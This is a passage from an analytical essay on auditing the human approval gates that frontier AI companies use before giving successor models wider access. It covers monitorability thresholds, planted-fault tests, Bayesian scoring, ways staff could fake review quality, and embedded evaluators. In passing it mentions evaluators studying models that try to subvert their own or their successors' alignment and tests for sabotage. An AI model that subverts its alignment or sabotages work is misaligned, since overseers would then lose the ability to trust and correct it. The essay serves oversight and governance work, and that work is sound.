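OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) came closer to proposing a threshold. It argues that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they go beyond successive capability thresholds, and that the criteria for passing the lowest one should focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably people can monitor a model's behaviour. The post gives no value for the threshold and no pass mark for monitorability, and it concedes that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". In a message quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive called the limits a "high-level idea" and said the details will matter a lot.

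OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, along with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower values mean better predictions. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes a common limit that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. He leaves both the limit and the milestone for the industry to settle.

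He also lists weaknesses in the measure. Companies test on different datasets, so their perplexity values are hard to compare. Letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a model could gain dangerous abilities without crossing the limit.

Anthropic's chief executive proposes a law with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the law's capability thresholds only as "certain" thresholds. Regulators could block models that exceed them without matching safeguards. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* adds that regulators could block training and internal deployment as well as commercial release.

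All of these limits apply to the successor or to the timetable. They would help decide when a company needs stronger safeguards. But somebody would still have to judge whether the safeguards were strong enough, and that judgement could be as empty as any other approval. An approval gate therefore needs thresholds for the quality of the review itself.

### Fixed values, changes and pass marks

A threshold for a gate can be a fixed value, a change from the gate's own past, or a pass mark on a test.

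Fixed thresholds work best when they follow from arithmetic or logic. Reading 10,000 words takes about 42 minutes at an ordinary speed, so reviewing a document of that length should take at least that long. Zero is a natural threshold for forecast skill because it means the forecasts are no better than the baseline. Other fixed thresholds are harder to defend. For example, nobody can say whether a committee should refuse 5% or 15% of successors without knowing how many are flawed.

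A threshold based on change avoids some of that difficulty. Chan and colleagues track changes in the need for oversight rather than its absolute level, because people disagree about how much delay and expense safety is worth. Similarly, a company and its auditor can agree that review time has halved without agreeing on how long a review should take. But such a threshold can miss a slow decline. If each review takes 10% less time per page than the one before, no single drop exceeds a limit of 25%, but after five drops the reviewers spend 41% less time per page. The auditor should therefore compare each review with a fixed period, such as the gate's first five reviews. Even then, a gate that was empty from the start will pass, because there is no decline to measure.

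A pass mark on planted faults is the most direct of these thresholds, but it forces a choice between two errors. This table compares reviewers who catch 80% of faults with reviewers who catch 30%:

| Pass mark | Chance that the 80% reviewers fail | Chance that the 30% reviewers pass |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 faults | 26% | 3% |
| 3 of 5 faults | 6% | 16% |
| 9 of 14 faults | 4% | 1% |

With five faults, a company can reduce one error rate only by increasing the other. It can keep both low by using 14 faults, but the test then takes much longer.

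Bodkin and colleagues present their comprehension audit as a "specific, actionable threshold", since a failure stops every release that depends on the work, a consequence the companies' published metrics lack. But auditors still have to decide how good an answer must be and how many failures make a pattern, so the difficult judgement moves to the grading.

### An illustrative set of thresholds

The values below are examples. A company should replace them as it collects its own data and write down each new value before starting the reviews it applies to.

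| Measure | Illustrative threshold | Reason | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Reviewers approve 20 submissions in a row exactly as submitted, and the register of candidates shows no safety failures | A gate that changes or refuses 15% of submissions would have such a run only 4% of the time | Minor updates; a gate that rightly changes only 5% has such a run 36% of the time |
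| Review time | The committee spends under 42 minutes per 10,000 words of required evidence, or 40% less than in its first five reviews | Below 42 minutes, an ordinary reader can't finish the file; the 40% is a judgement | Fast readers; tools that took over routine checks; earlier work that nobody logged |
| Dissent | Five reviewers record no doubts in their sealed first verdicts on 10 successors in a row | If each independently doubts 5% of successors, this happens 8% of the time | A run of plainly sound successors |
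| Forecasts | Skill is below zero on 100 questions about at least five successors | Assuming no change would have been more accurate | Successors that barely differ from their predecessors; one surprising model that affects many answers |
| Effect of refusals | A refused successor gets the refused access without a material change or new evidence | One case shows that the company can ignore its reviewers | A refusal that rested on a mistake, if nobody logged the correction |
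| Catch rate | Reviewers catch fewer than 3 of 5 planted faults | Reviewers who catch 30% of faults fail 84% of the time | Bad luck; a fault that left no trace in the file |

A working gate will occasionally cross one of these six thresholds. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, there would be at least one false alarm in about 26% of years. A company that treated every crossing as a failure would soon learn to ignore them.

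The consequence should depend on the measure. A long run of approvals, a fall in review time, an absence of dissent or poor forecasts should start an inquiry. If reviewers fail a test with planted faults, or the company ignores a refusal, that should count as failure unless someone finds a specific error in the measurement.

### Combining the signs

Suppose review time has fallen at 60% of empty gates and 20% of working ones. By Bayes' rule, a fall triples the odds that a gate is empty, so an auditor who gave that a 50% chance should raise it to 75%. Suppose long runs of approvals and missing dissent also each appear at 60% of empty gates and 20% of working ones. If the three signs were independent, seeing all of them would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the auditor's estimate from 50% to 96%.

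The three signs are unlikely to be independent. A year of minor updates can lead to shorter reviews, unanimous verdicts and universal approval without anything being wrong. If the signs always appeared together, the approvals and the missing dissent would add no evidence beyond the fall in review time, and the auditor should stay at 75%. The true figure will usually lie between 75% and 96%, and the auditor can narrow that range by looking for the shared cause. If the signs persist when the committee reviews a major new model, minor updates don't explain them.

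Chan and colleagues say that metrics are most useful in combination, because one can make up for another's weaknesses. They would worry, for example, if a company used AI more in high-stakes decisions and also found more defects in AI-generated work. Those measures come from separate sources, a staff survey and a later inspection of the output. At an approval gate, the approval rate, review time and dissent all come from the same meetings, whereas forecast scores depend on later results and the catch rate depends on faults that a tester chose. An auditor therefore learns more when the meeting records agree with outside evidence than when they agree with each other.

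A gate should meet two minimum requirements before it gets credit for its hours, objections and forecasts: reviewers catch enough planted faults, and refusals take effect. If everything were averaged into a single score, a committee with excellent forecasts but no power to stop a release would get a respectable score, although its approval would be empty. This approach adapts a rule Ahn suggests for judging uses of AI, which is to exclude whatever fails a minimum requirement and then compare the rest on several criteria. Ahn designed the rule to protect people's rights and has not tested it, but it suits a gate as well.

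A bad test result can outweigh good records. Suppose an auditor reads the records and puts the odds at 4 to 1 that the reviewers catch 80% of flaws rather than 30%. The reviewers then catch only one of five planted flaws. That result has a probability of 0.6% if they catch 80% of flaws and 36% if they catch 30%, so it is about 56 times as likely with the weaker reviewers. The odds fall to about 1 to 14, which leaves a 7% chance that the reviewers are as good as their records suggested.

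A good test result doesn't excuse bad paperwork to the same extent, because planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

### Two gates with the same approval rate

Alder and Birch are fictional AI companies. Each has a committee of five, and each committee has approved 15 successors out of 15.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Hours per 10,000 words, first five reviews | 5.1 | 5.2 |
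| Hours per 10,000 words, last five reviews | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| Written objections | 11, all answered; 4 led to a new safeguard | None |
| Forecast skill on 120 questions | +0.25 | −0.10 |
| Planted faults caught | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The approvals alone can't distinguish the committee at Alder from the one at Birch. Suppose 5% of submitted successors are flawed and each committee is equally likely, at the start, to catch 80% of flaws or 30%. After 15 straight approvals, the chance that a committee catches 80% is about 40% for both. The results from the planted faults then change that chance to about 99% for Alder and 1% for Birch.

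Those figures overstate the certainty because they assume only two kinds of committee, and real committees vary more than that. Alder's five catches out of five support a catch rate above 55%, and Birch's one out of five is compatible with a rate as high as 66%, so the two ranges overlap. The committees are still unlikely to be equally good. If they were, and had caught six of the ten faults between them, Alder would have caught all five of its own only about 2% of the time.

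The other records make the difference more convincing because they fit the test results and partly come from different sources. Birch's reviewers spend 63% less time on each page than before, which could explain why they miss faults and forecast badly. The objections at Alder show that reviewers found problems before the vote, which helps explain why they had nothing left to refuse. Alder's approvals should count as some evidence of safety, but Birch's should not count until its committee improves.

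Alder's record also has a gap, because its committee has never refused a successor and nobody knows whether a refusal would have an effect. The four objections that led to new safeguards partly answer this, and the auditor should find out what the developers had to do or give up because of them. An objection that delayed a flagship model by three weeks against its developers' wishes would be good evidence that the committee has power, but the objections would be hardly any evidence if all four only added a paragraph to the user guide.

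Mixed results need more thought. Even with Alder's hours and objections, Birch would fail if its reviewers still caught only one fault in five. If Alder's hours had fallen by 63% but its reviewers still caught every fault, the auditor should check whether better tools explain the drop before marking the committee down.

### How a company can fake the signs

Once a threshold has consequences, people have a reason to stay on the right side of it without doing the work.

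A committee that will face an inquiry after 20 straight approvals can avoid it by refusing the nineteenth submission, ideally a minor update that isn't urgent, and approving it the following week. An auditor can detect this by checking whether refusals tend to come just before the limit and whether any involve important models. Counting only refusals that led to a material change also helps.

Reviewers can log hours by leaving a file open on the screen. Recording their keystrokes would be intrusive and easy to get around. A tester can instead plant faults in the parts that reviewers say they read. Someone who logged three hours on an appendix and missed an obviously altered number in it may have made an honest mistake, but if this happens repeatedly, the logged hours are weak evidence of careful reading.

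Staged dissent may be spread too evenly among reviewers. Suppose five reviewers raise 15 objections in a year, exactly three each. If each objection were equally likely to come from any of them, this split would occur about once in 180 years. An auditor should also ask what would have satisfied each objector. A reviewer with a real doubt can usually name a test or a safeguard, whereas someone who objects only because it is their turn may withdraw the objection after any reply.

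A subtler trick is for the company to ask easy questions and choose a poor baseline. With a good baseline, reviewers would gain nothing from easy questions, because the baseline would do well on them too. But suppose everyone knows an event is very unlikely, and the baseline gives it a probability of 20%. If the event doesn't happen, reviewers who said 1% will have a squared error of 0.0001, against 0.04 for the baseline, and their skill on that question will be almost perfect. An outsider should therefore set both the questions and the baseline, using the predecessor's measured behaviour where possible.

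In a comprehension audit, staff can give memorised answers about the work they approved. Memorisation helps much less if the auditor changes one fact and asks what follows. For example, a team that understands its sabotage test should be able to say how its conclusion would change if the model had failed twice as often, or if the test had covered only short tasks.

A company can even make refusals look effective by announcing an unrealistically early release date, so that any refusal appears to cause a delay. The developers' own schedule, which shows when computers and staff become available, should reveal this.

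One measure is fairly easy to fake, but several that have to agree are much harder. Reviewers who pretend to read will ask few useful questions, make poor forecasts and miss planted faults. A company can publish its thresholds and still keep secret which successor, page or reviewer the auditor will check next. It should also avoid tying bonuses to the results, because people who would lose money over a missed fault have a strong reason to find out where the tester put it.

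### The dispute over numerical limits

Bodkin and colleagues describe a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Participants were nevertheless sceptical that anyone could draw a useful red line for it. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI ever faster.

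Loss of control over AI development, which people worry about, is hard to define. They can measure the share of code that AI writes, but a company could exceed any limit on that share safely, or stay below it while a few AI-written changes did great harm. Similarly, the hours reviewers spend per page are easy to count, but they don't establish whether the reviewers would have refused a dangerous model, which is what matters.

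Numerical thresholds can also make reviewers less careful. A committee that used to spend five hours on each 10,000 words may cut back to three and a half once it learns that only a fall of more than 40% has consequences. Nobody has enough data to say that 40% is a better threshold than 30%, so a precise figure can make a guess look better supported than it is.

The main argument for setting limits in advance is that otherwise the company decides afterwards what counts as good enough. Tech Trenches makes this complaint about Anthropic's delay to its next training run, because outsiders never saw the original date and the pause lasts until Anthropic itself is satisfied. The delay may have been sincere, but Anthropic did not specify beforehand any result that would oblige it to keep waiting. A number written down in advance may be badly chosen, but outsiders can at least see whether the company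 kept to it.

An imperfect measure can also be better than the one it replaces. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure of AI progress. He quotes a commentator at METR who is unsure whether it is exactly right for pacing development but thinks it is much better than computing power alone, because companies are learning to get more out of the same computers.

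The researchers' objection also applies less strongly to an approval gate than to an intelligence explosion. Whether a committee notices a concealed incident is fairly concrete, and planting a fault tests something close to it. A badly chosen limit also does less damage if crossing it only prompts an inquiry or reduces trust in the approval than if it bans a model outright.

The case for limits seems stronger, provided people can overrule them openly. A named person should be able to overrule a crossed limit by giving a written reason and a date for the next test. If the company does this every time, the auditor has evidence that its thresholds have little effect.

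### What crossing a threshold should mean

When a gate fails, the auditor should stop counting its approvals as evidence of safety. In the formula for the odds of a flaw, this means setting the ratio of the two approval probabilities to 1. If 5% of submissions are flawed, a committee that catches 80% of flawed successors and approves 98% of sound ones reduces the share of flawed models among those it approves to about 1.1%. After a failure, the auditor should go back to assuming that 5% are flawed. This may be slightly harsh, because if Birch's reviewers really catch 30% of flaws, their approval reduces the share to 3.6%. But one catch in five tests is too little evidence to rely on.

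Most of Birch's successors would still be sound, but the company can't cite the committee's approval in a safety case or risk report and needs other support for its decision. It could ask different reviewers to judge the same file, run tests that the developers did not design, or limit the successor's access so that a missed flaw would do less harm.

A failed test also casts doubt on earlier approvals. If a committee passed its test in January and failed in July, nobody knows when its reviews got worse. The company should re-examine the successors approved in between, starting with those that have the widest access.

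To regain trust, the committee should pass a new test with unfamiliar faults. A return to longer hours isn't enough, because reviewers can increase their hours immediately. The company must also report every attempt. Reviewers who catch only 30% of faults have a 16% chance of passing a test that requires three out of five. If they can retake it, their chance of passing within four attempts is 51%, even if they haven't improved.

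## Who should track the signs and act on them

Someone other than the reviewers has to keep the decision log, plant the faults and respond to a bad result, because reviewers who have just failed a test should not decide whether it was fair. Whoever does this needs access to the records, enough skill to judge the evidence, and independence from the people a bad result would hurt. Someone also needs the power to stop a successor.

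| Candidate | What they can see | Whom they depend on | Skill | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff and internal auditors | Nearly everything | The company, for their jobs | High | Report to their superiors |
| Board committee | What others bring to it | The company, for most of its information | Varies | Delay or halt a release, if its powers allow |
| Embedded evaluators | What their contract allows | The company, for access and sometimes money | High | Publish findings, within limits |
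| Licensed or statutory auditors | What the law or licence requires | Usually their clients, for fees | Untested at approval gates | Refuse to certify |
| Government bodies | What companies must report or choose to share | Elected politicians | Uneven | Fine or restrict, if a law allows it |
| Employees who report concerns | Their own work, in detail | The company, for their jobs | High in their own field | Alert people with more power |

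No candidate is strong in all four columns, so the work has to be divided.

### The company's own staff

Safety staff and internal auditors can collect records that outsiders would struggle to get. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start with the measures that take the least effort: a survey on the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, a record of how researchers spend their time, and a list of what AI systems may do without permission. At an approval gate, the time records would help show how long reviewers spend on the evidence.

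Outsiders have less reason to trust what the company then reports. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, the lead researcher on those metrics, as saying that companies run models internally with some safeguards switched off, and that their published evaluations may not represent how they use the models. He was speaking generally, but if he is right, an evidence file could describe safeguards that the successor will not have at that gate.

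Internal auditors are better placed than safety staff to keep the decision log, because safety staff often help to write the evidence file or vote on it. But an ordinary process audit is not enough. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Audits under this standard check whether management processes exist, and a company can have well-documented processes even when its human approval is empty.

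### The board committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to stop a successor at that company. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release. The company's October 2025 restructuring agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware also let the committee require safety measures, up to halting a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors those agreements, calls safety and security "the narrow domain in which total nonprofit control survived the restructuring". It argues that the nonprofit must therefore answer for how it handled the Hugging Face breach.

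The committee mostly learns what managers choose to tell it, a weakness that a new agreement partly corrects. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the committee will receive the nonprofit research lab's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes about its access directly to the committee.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, may lead to more board committees. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. But the accord is voluntary, so a company can satisfy it with a committee that receives reports and has no power to stop anything.

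### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with continuing access to its models, records and staff. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive pledged to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, promised the same. The terms that the two companies have since agreed differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
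|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 | 13 November 2026 |
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved staff | A handful of models, selected evaluations, safety case documents |
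| Publication | No prior approval; redactions only in narrow categories | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions | One report, with nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI may request redactions |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describe the terms for METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval, while those in the lowest do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison is too favorable, because a bank cannot remove its inspectors, whereas Anthropic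 invited METR voluntarily.

*Our first phase of embedded assessments* names two more assessors at OpenAI, METR and Goodfire. METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

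These limits matter for an approval gate because much of the evidence about dissent is in messages and conversations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will examine whether models try to subvert their own alignment or their successors'. That work is valuable, but it doesn't cover the people who approve the models. According to thezvi, Apollo may publish what it learns from talks with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a reviewer told Apollo that she had objected to a successor, and there was no written record of her objection, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation to publish her account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could still say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

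As thezvi points out, none of the four projects examines whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The closest plan is a follow-up of about eight weeks that OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold in early 2027, which would include information on how evaluation results inform decisions to release a model. An auditor of OpenAI's release approvals should watch this project most closely, because it could show whether a bad test result has ever changed a decision to release a model.

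Brundage and colleagues (2026) offer a scale for grading such arrangements. As Bodkin and colleagues describe it, the scale has four assurance levels, from AAL-1 (limited) to AAL-4 (very high). From AAL-2 upwards, outside auditors need deep access for at least several months and the authority to interview staff about how processes work in practice. Apollo's four months may be long enough, but a list of pre-approved interviewees seems to fall short of that authority. Six weeks is too short for AAL-2, however deep the access. METR's position at Anthropic looks closer to the standard, provided it lasts and METR examines decisions as well as models.

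Evaluators who have too little time with the records must delegate their judgement. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had two days on site at first and six in the end. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, although they considered the agents' judgement much worse than a human researcher's. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) An approval gate is easier to audit without delegating, since two people could read the full record of a dozen decisions themselves.

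Evaluators' need for income can also compromise their independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's criteria rule out holding equity in the company. Accenture is big enough that it probably doesn't need Anthropic's fees, but the joint business gives it a reason to avoid a damaging report. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, so it has no fees from it to protect, but it still depends on OpenAI for access and hopes for a longer engagement next year.

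### Laws and public authorities

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company reviews risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use one extensively in-house, so the law covers the two decisions that matter most for successors. But it doesn't require the company to log individual decisions, record how many hours reviewers spent, or preserve their objections.

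SB 53 could still help indirectly, because a developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a company promises in its framework to log every verdict and test its reviewers with planted faults, those promises become legally binding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's code of practice, so one such promise could count under both the law and the code. But companies have a strong incentive to keep their wording vague.

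*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Legislators know too little about AI to write detailed rules, so they let companies design their own risk management and give public bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. The report says SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's bill SB 315. It also says California will need to strengthen its capacity for outside assessment. Without it, a state can compare a company's framework with its press releases but can't find out what happened in a review.

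Two other Californian bills addressed the shortage of assessors. A 2025 version of AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Hadfield and Clark (2026), in which governments license private regulators and require developers to submit to one. Licensing can protect auditors from pressure by their clients, because a regulator can withdraw the licence of an auditor who is too lenient, but it doesn't provide the skills that hardly anyone has yet. Even the US banking regulators, who have supervised the checking of financial models for years, excluded generative and agentic AI from their 2026 guidance because it is new and changing quickly.

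The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include the systems in this debate. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies may sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories are expected to report how they decided to proceed with a model and whether outsiders contributed to the decision, which is closer to a decision log than anything in SB 53. The code also encourages companies to let staff challenge decisions about serious risks, but it sets no minimum number of review hours and does not require a record of each objection.

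The US federal government's AI testing centre, CAISI, relies on voluntary agreements, concentrates on national security and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact", according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body that AI companies would fund and the government would oversee. According to TechCentral, companies would at first submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release, and approval could later become compulsory. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US telecommunications regulator, objected that under voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

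Government testers such as CAISI examine the successor rather than the company's reviewers, but their results could still help measure how well those reviewers catch flaws. If CAISI finds a serious flaw in a successor that the company's committee has already approved, and the flaw was visible in the evidence file, the committee missed it. The case then belongs in the committee's record, alongside its results on planted faults. CAISI would need to test after the committee's verdict or withhold its results until then.

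### Employees who report concerns

A reviewer may be the only person who knows that an approval was empty. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, which should include most people on a release committee. The company may not punish them for telling the authorities, or a colleague with power to investigate, that it has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report the disclosures to its directors every quarter.

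The protection is narrow because the act defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A reviewer who knows only that her colleagues approved three successors without opening the files might not meet that standard. She would have a stronger case if the company's framework promised a careful review, because she could then report the broken promise under the act.

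Company policy can extend the protection or undermine it. OpenAI operates an anonymous telephone and web line and says that staff may report to government agencies, including California's attorney general. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also lists "using non-approved communication channels" as an example of misconduct. Companies have good reasons for such a rule, since they may have a legal duty to keep business records. But an employee could break it by texting a genuine safety concern to an embedded evaluator from a private phone.

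CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI dismissed three employees for how they had accessed and handled sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals, but reviewers who share that fear will tell evaluators less. A contract with embedded evaluators should therefore name a channel that staff are always allowed to use to talk to them, and let the evaluators choose whom they interview.

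### Publication, confidential reports and industry totals

The people who run an approval gate can publish its records, show them to a few outsiders in confidence, or pool the numbers from several companies. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with figures combined into industry-wide totals, and note that some metrics may be suitable only for auditors or key officials. They also recommend that outside groups estimate what they can from public sources and build tools such as surveys and time-tracking software.

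The usual objection to publication is that it would reveal trade secrets, and METR's report of 5 November 2026 on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research shows how much can be withheld for that reason. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk "were redacted". In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and so increase the danger.

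That argument is reasonable for research methods but much weaker for an approval gate. Knowing that reviewers spent 40 hours on a file and caught three of five planted faults would not help a competitor train a model. The number of submissions might reveal a little about future products, but publishing it a few months late would solve that. The text of an objection is more sensitive, because it may describe a security weakness that the company has not fixed. The company can publish the numbers and keep the objections confidential.

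Someone independent should still check what the company withholds. METR (2026) did this for one of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, reading the full version and judging the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covered a different report, which relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, but did not assess whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. Readers can place more confidence in the first kind of review.

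Companies also want time to fix problems before findings are published. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September include such a delay. A delay makes sense for a security hole. But if an assessor finds that reviewers miss planted faults, the company could train the reviewers for a month and publish only the better second result. The assessor should be free to publish both results.

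Detailed records also expose the reviewers to the workplace surveillance that Mitchell and colleagues warn about. The auditor needs to know how many hours each reviewer spent on each part of the file, but managers need only the committee's totals. The company can delete the individual figures once the auditor has checked them.

People who know their comments will be kept may also soften a doubt that could embarrass them later, or add one to protect themselves. Unusually good evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve, where members of the interest-rate committee learned in 1993 that transcripts of their meetings would become public after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members became less willing to openly disagree with the chairman's proposals. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) also found more conformity among less experienced members, but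 those members seemed to prepare more thoroughly too. The extra preparation fits older experiments by Mosier and colleagues, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked a machine's output more carefully.

An AI company's reviewers have another reason to be cautious about objecting, because a written objection can become evidence in court. A memo predicting an accident would hurt the company's defense in a lawsuit such as California's against OpenAI, so its lawyers may prefer that nobody write one. American aviation has reduced a similar problem since 1976 by having pilots report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator does not use the reports to punish pilots, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A law could protect reviewers from personal liability for doubts they recorded honestly. It should not protect the company,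 because the company could then ignore warnings without being held liable.

Industry totals avoid most of these problems but hide the worst gate. Suppose five companies each plant 15 faults. Reviewers at four of them catch 57 of 60, and reviewers at the fifth catch 3 of 15. The industry total is 60 of 75, or 80%, which looks respectable even though the fifth company's reviewers miss four faults in five. Totals also don't keep each company's figures confidential when few companies take part. With only two, each can subtract its own figures to learn the other's. Under SB 53, California must publish an anonymised report with totals for serious incidents every year from 2027. Totals are sensible for following a trend, but a regulator who has to act on a failing gate needs each company's figures.

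### One arrangement from start to finish

Birch is the fictional company whose reviewers caught one planted fault in five. Suppose that before the year began, it had divided the work like this:

| Task | Who does it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the decision log | Internal audit, which sends a copy to the evaluators the same day | Nobody can rewrite an entry unnoticed |
| Planting faults | Embedded evaluators from one nonprofit | They know the models but have no stake in the verdict |
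| Scoring | A second outside organisation | Those who chose the faults don't mark the answers |
| Suspending the gate | Automatic on a failed test; only the board committee can lift it early | Nobody has to find the courage to stop a release |

Birch pays both organisations' fees for two years into a separate account at the start, so it can't withhold money after a bad result. If it ends either contract early, it must tell the state regulator why. Everyone on the release committee knows that evaluators may plant faults, and the evaluators take the usual precautions to keep a false file from affecting a real decision.

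On 10 June the reviewers miss the fault in the year's fifth altered file. The scorer compares the sealed answers with the reviewers' written reasons and reports on 11 June that they caught one fault in five, below Birch's minimum of three. That afternoon, the system that gives successors new access stops accepting the committee's approvals. Two successors are waiting: a minor update for customers and a new flagship that Birch's researchers want to use internally.

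The head of development objects that one fault left no trace in the file, so nobody could have found it. The scorer checks, agrees and removes the case, which leaves one fault caught out of four. The suspension stands because reviewers who catch 80% of faults would do this badly only about 3% of the time, while those who catch 30% would do so about 65% of the time.

The board committee receives the full results, including the names of reviewers who missed each fault. Reviewers see their own results, and their managers see only the total. At its meeting on 16 June, the committee leaves the minor update on hold and appoints three outside experts to judge the flagship's file afresh. The experts notice that the test for sabotage used only short tasks, and they refuse internal access until the developers have run longer ones. The developers are unhappy to lose three weeks, but the delay is Birch's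 first evidence that a refusal has an effect.

Meanwhile, Birch's own reviewers practise on old files and take a new test with unfamiliar faults. They catch four of five, and the gate reopens on 30 July, seven weeks after it closed. The regulator learned of the suspension within 15 days and receives in confidence the log's figures each quarter. The public gets a yearly summary of the number of submissions and verdicts, both test results and the length of the suspension. If the board committee had lifted the suspension early, the evaluators would have been free to publish that fact and the committee's stated reason.

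The arrangement would cost little compared with a training run. At three days of work per altered file, ten files take the evaluators about six weeks. The scorer needs perhaps another two weeks, and the reviewers' time is additional. Delays are a bigger burden than this work, but there should be few of them if the company is right to expect its reviewers to pass.

If a board committee lifts every suspension, the automatic stop would be worthless, though the published reasons would at least expose the pattern. Evaluators who hope for a new contract may choose easier faults in the second year, so a different organisation should take over periodically.

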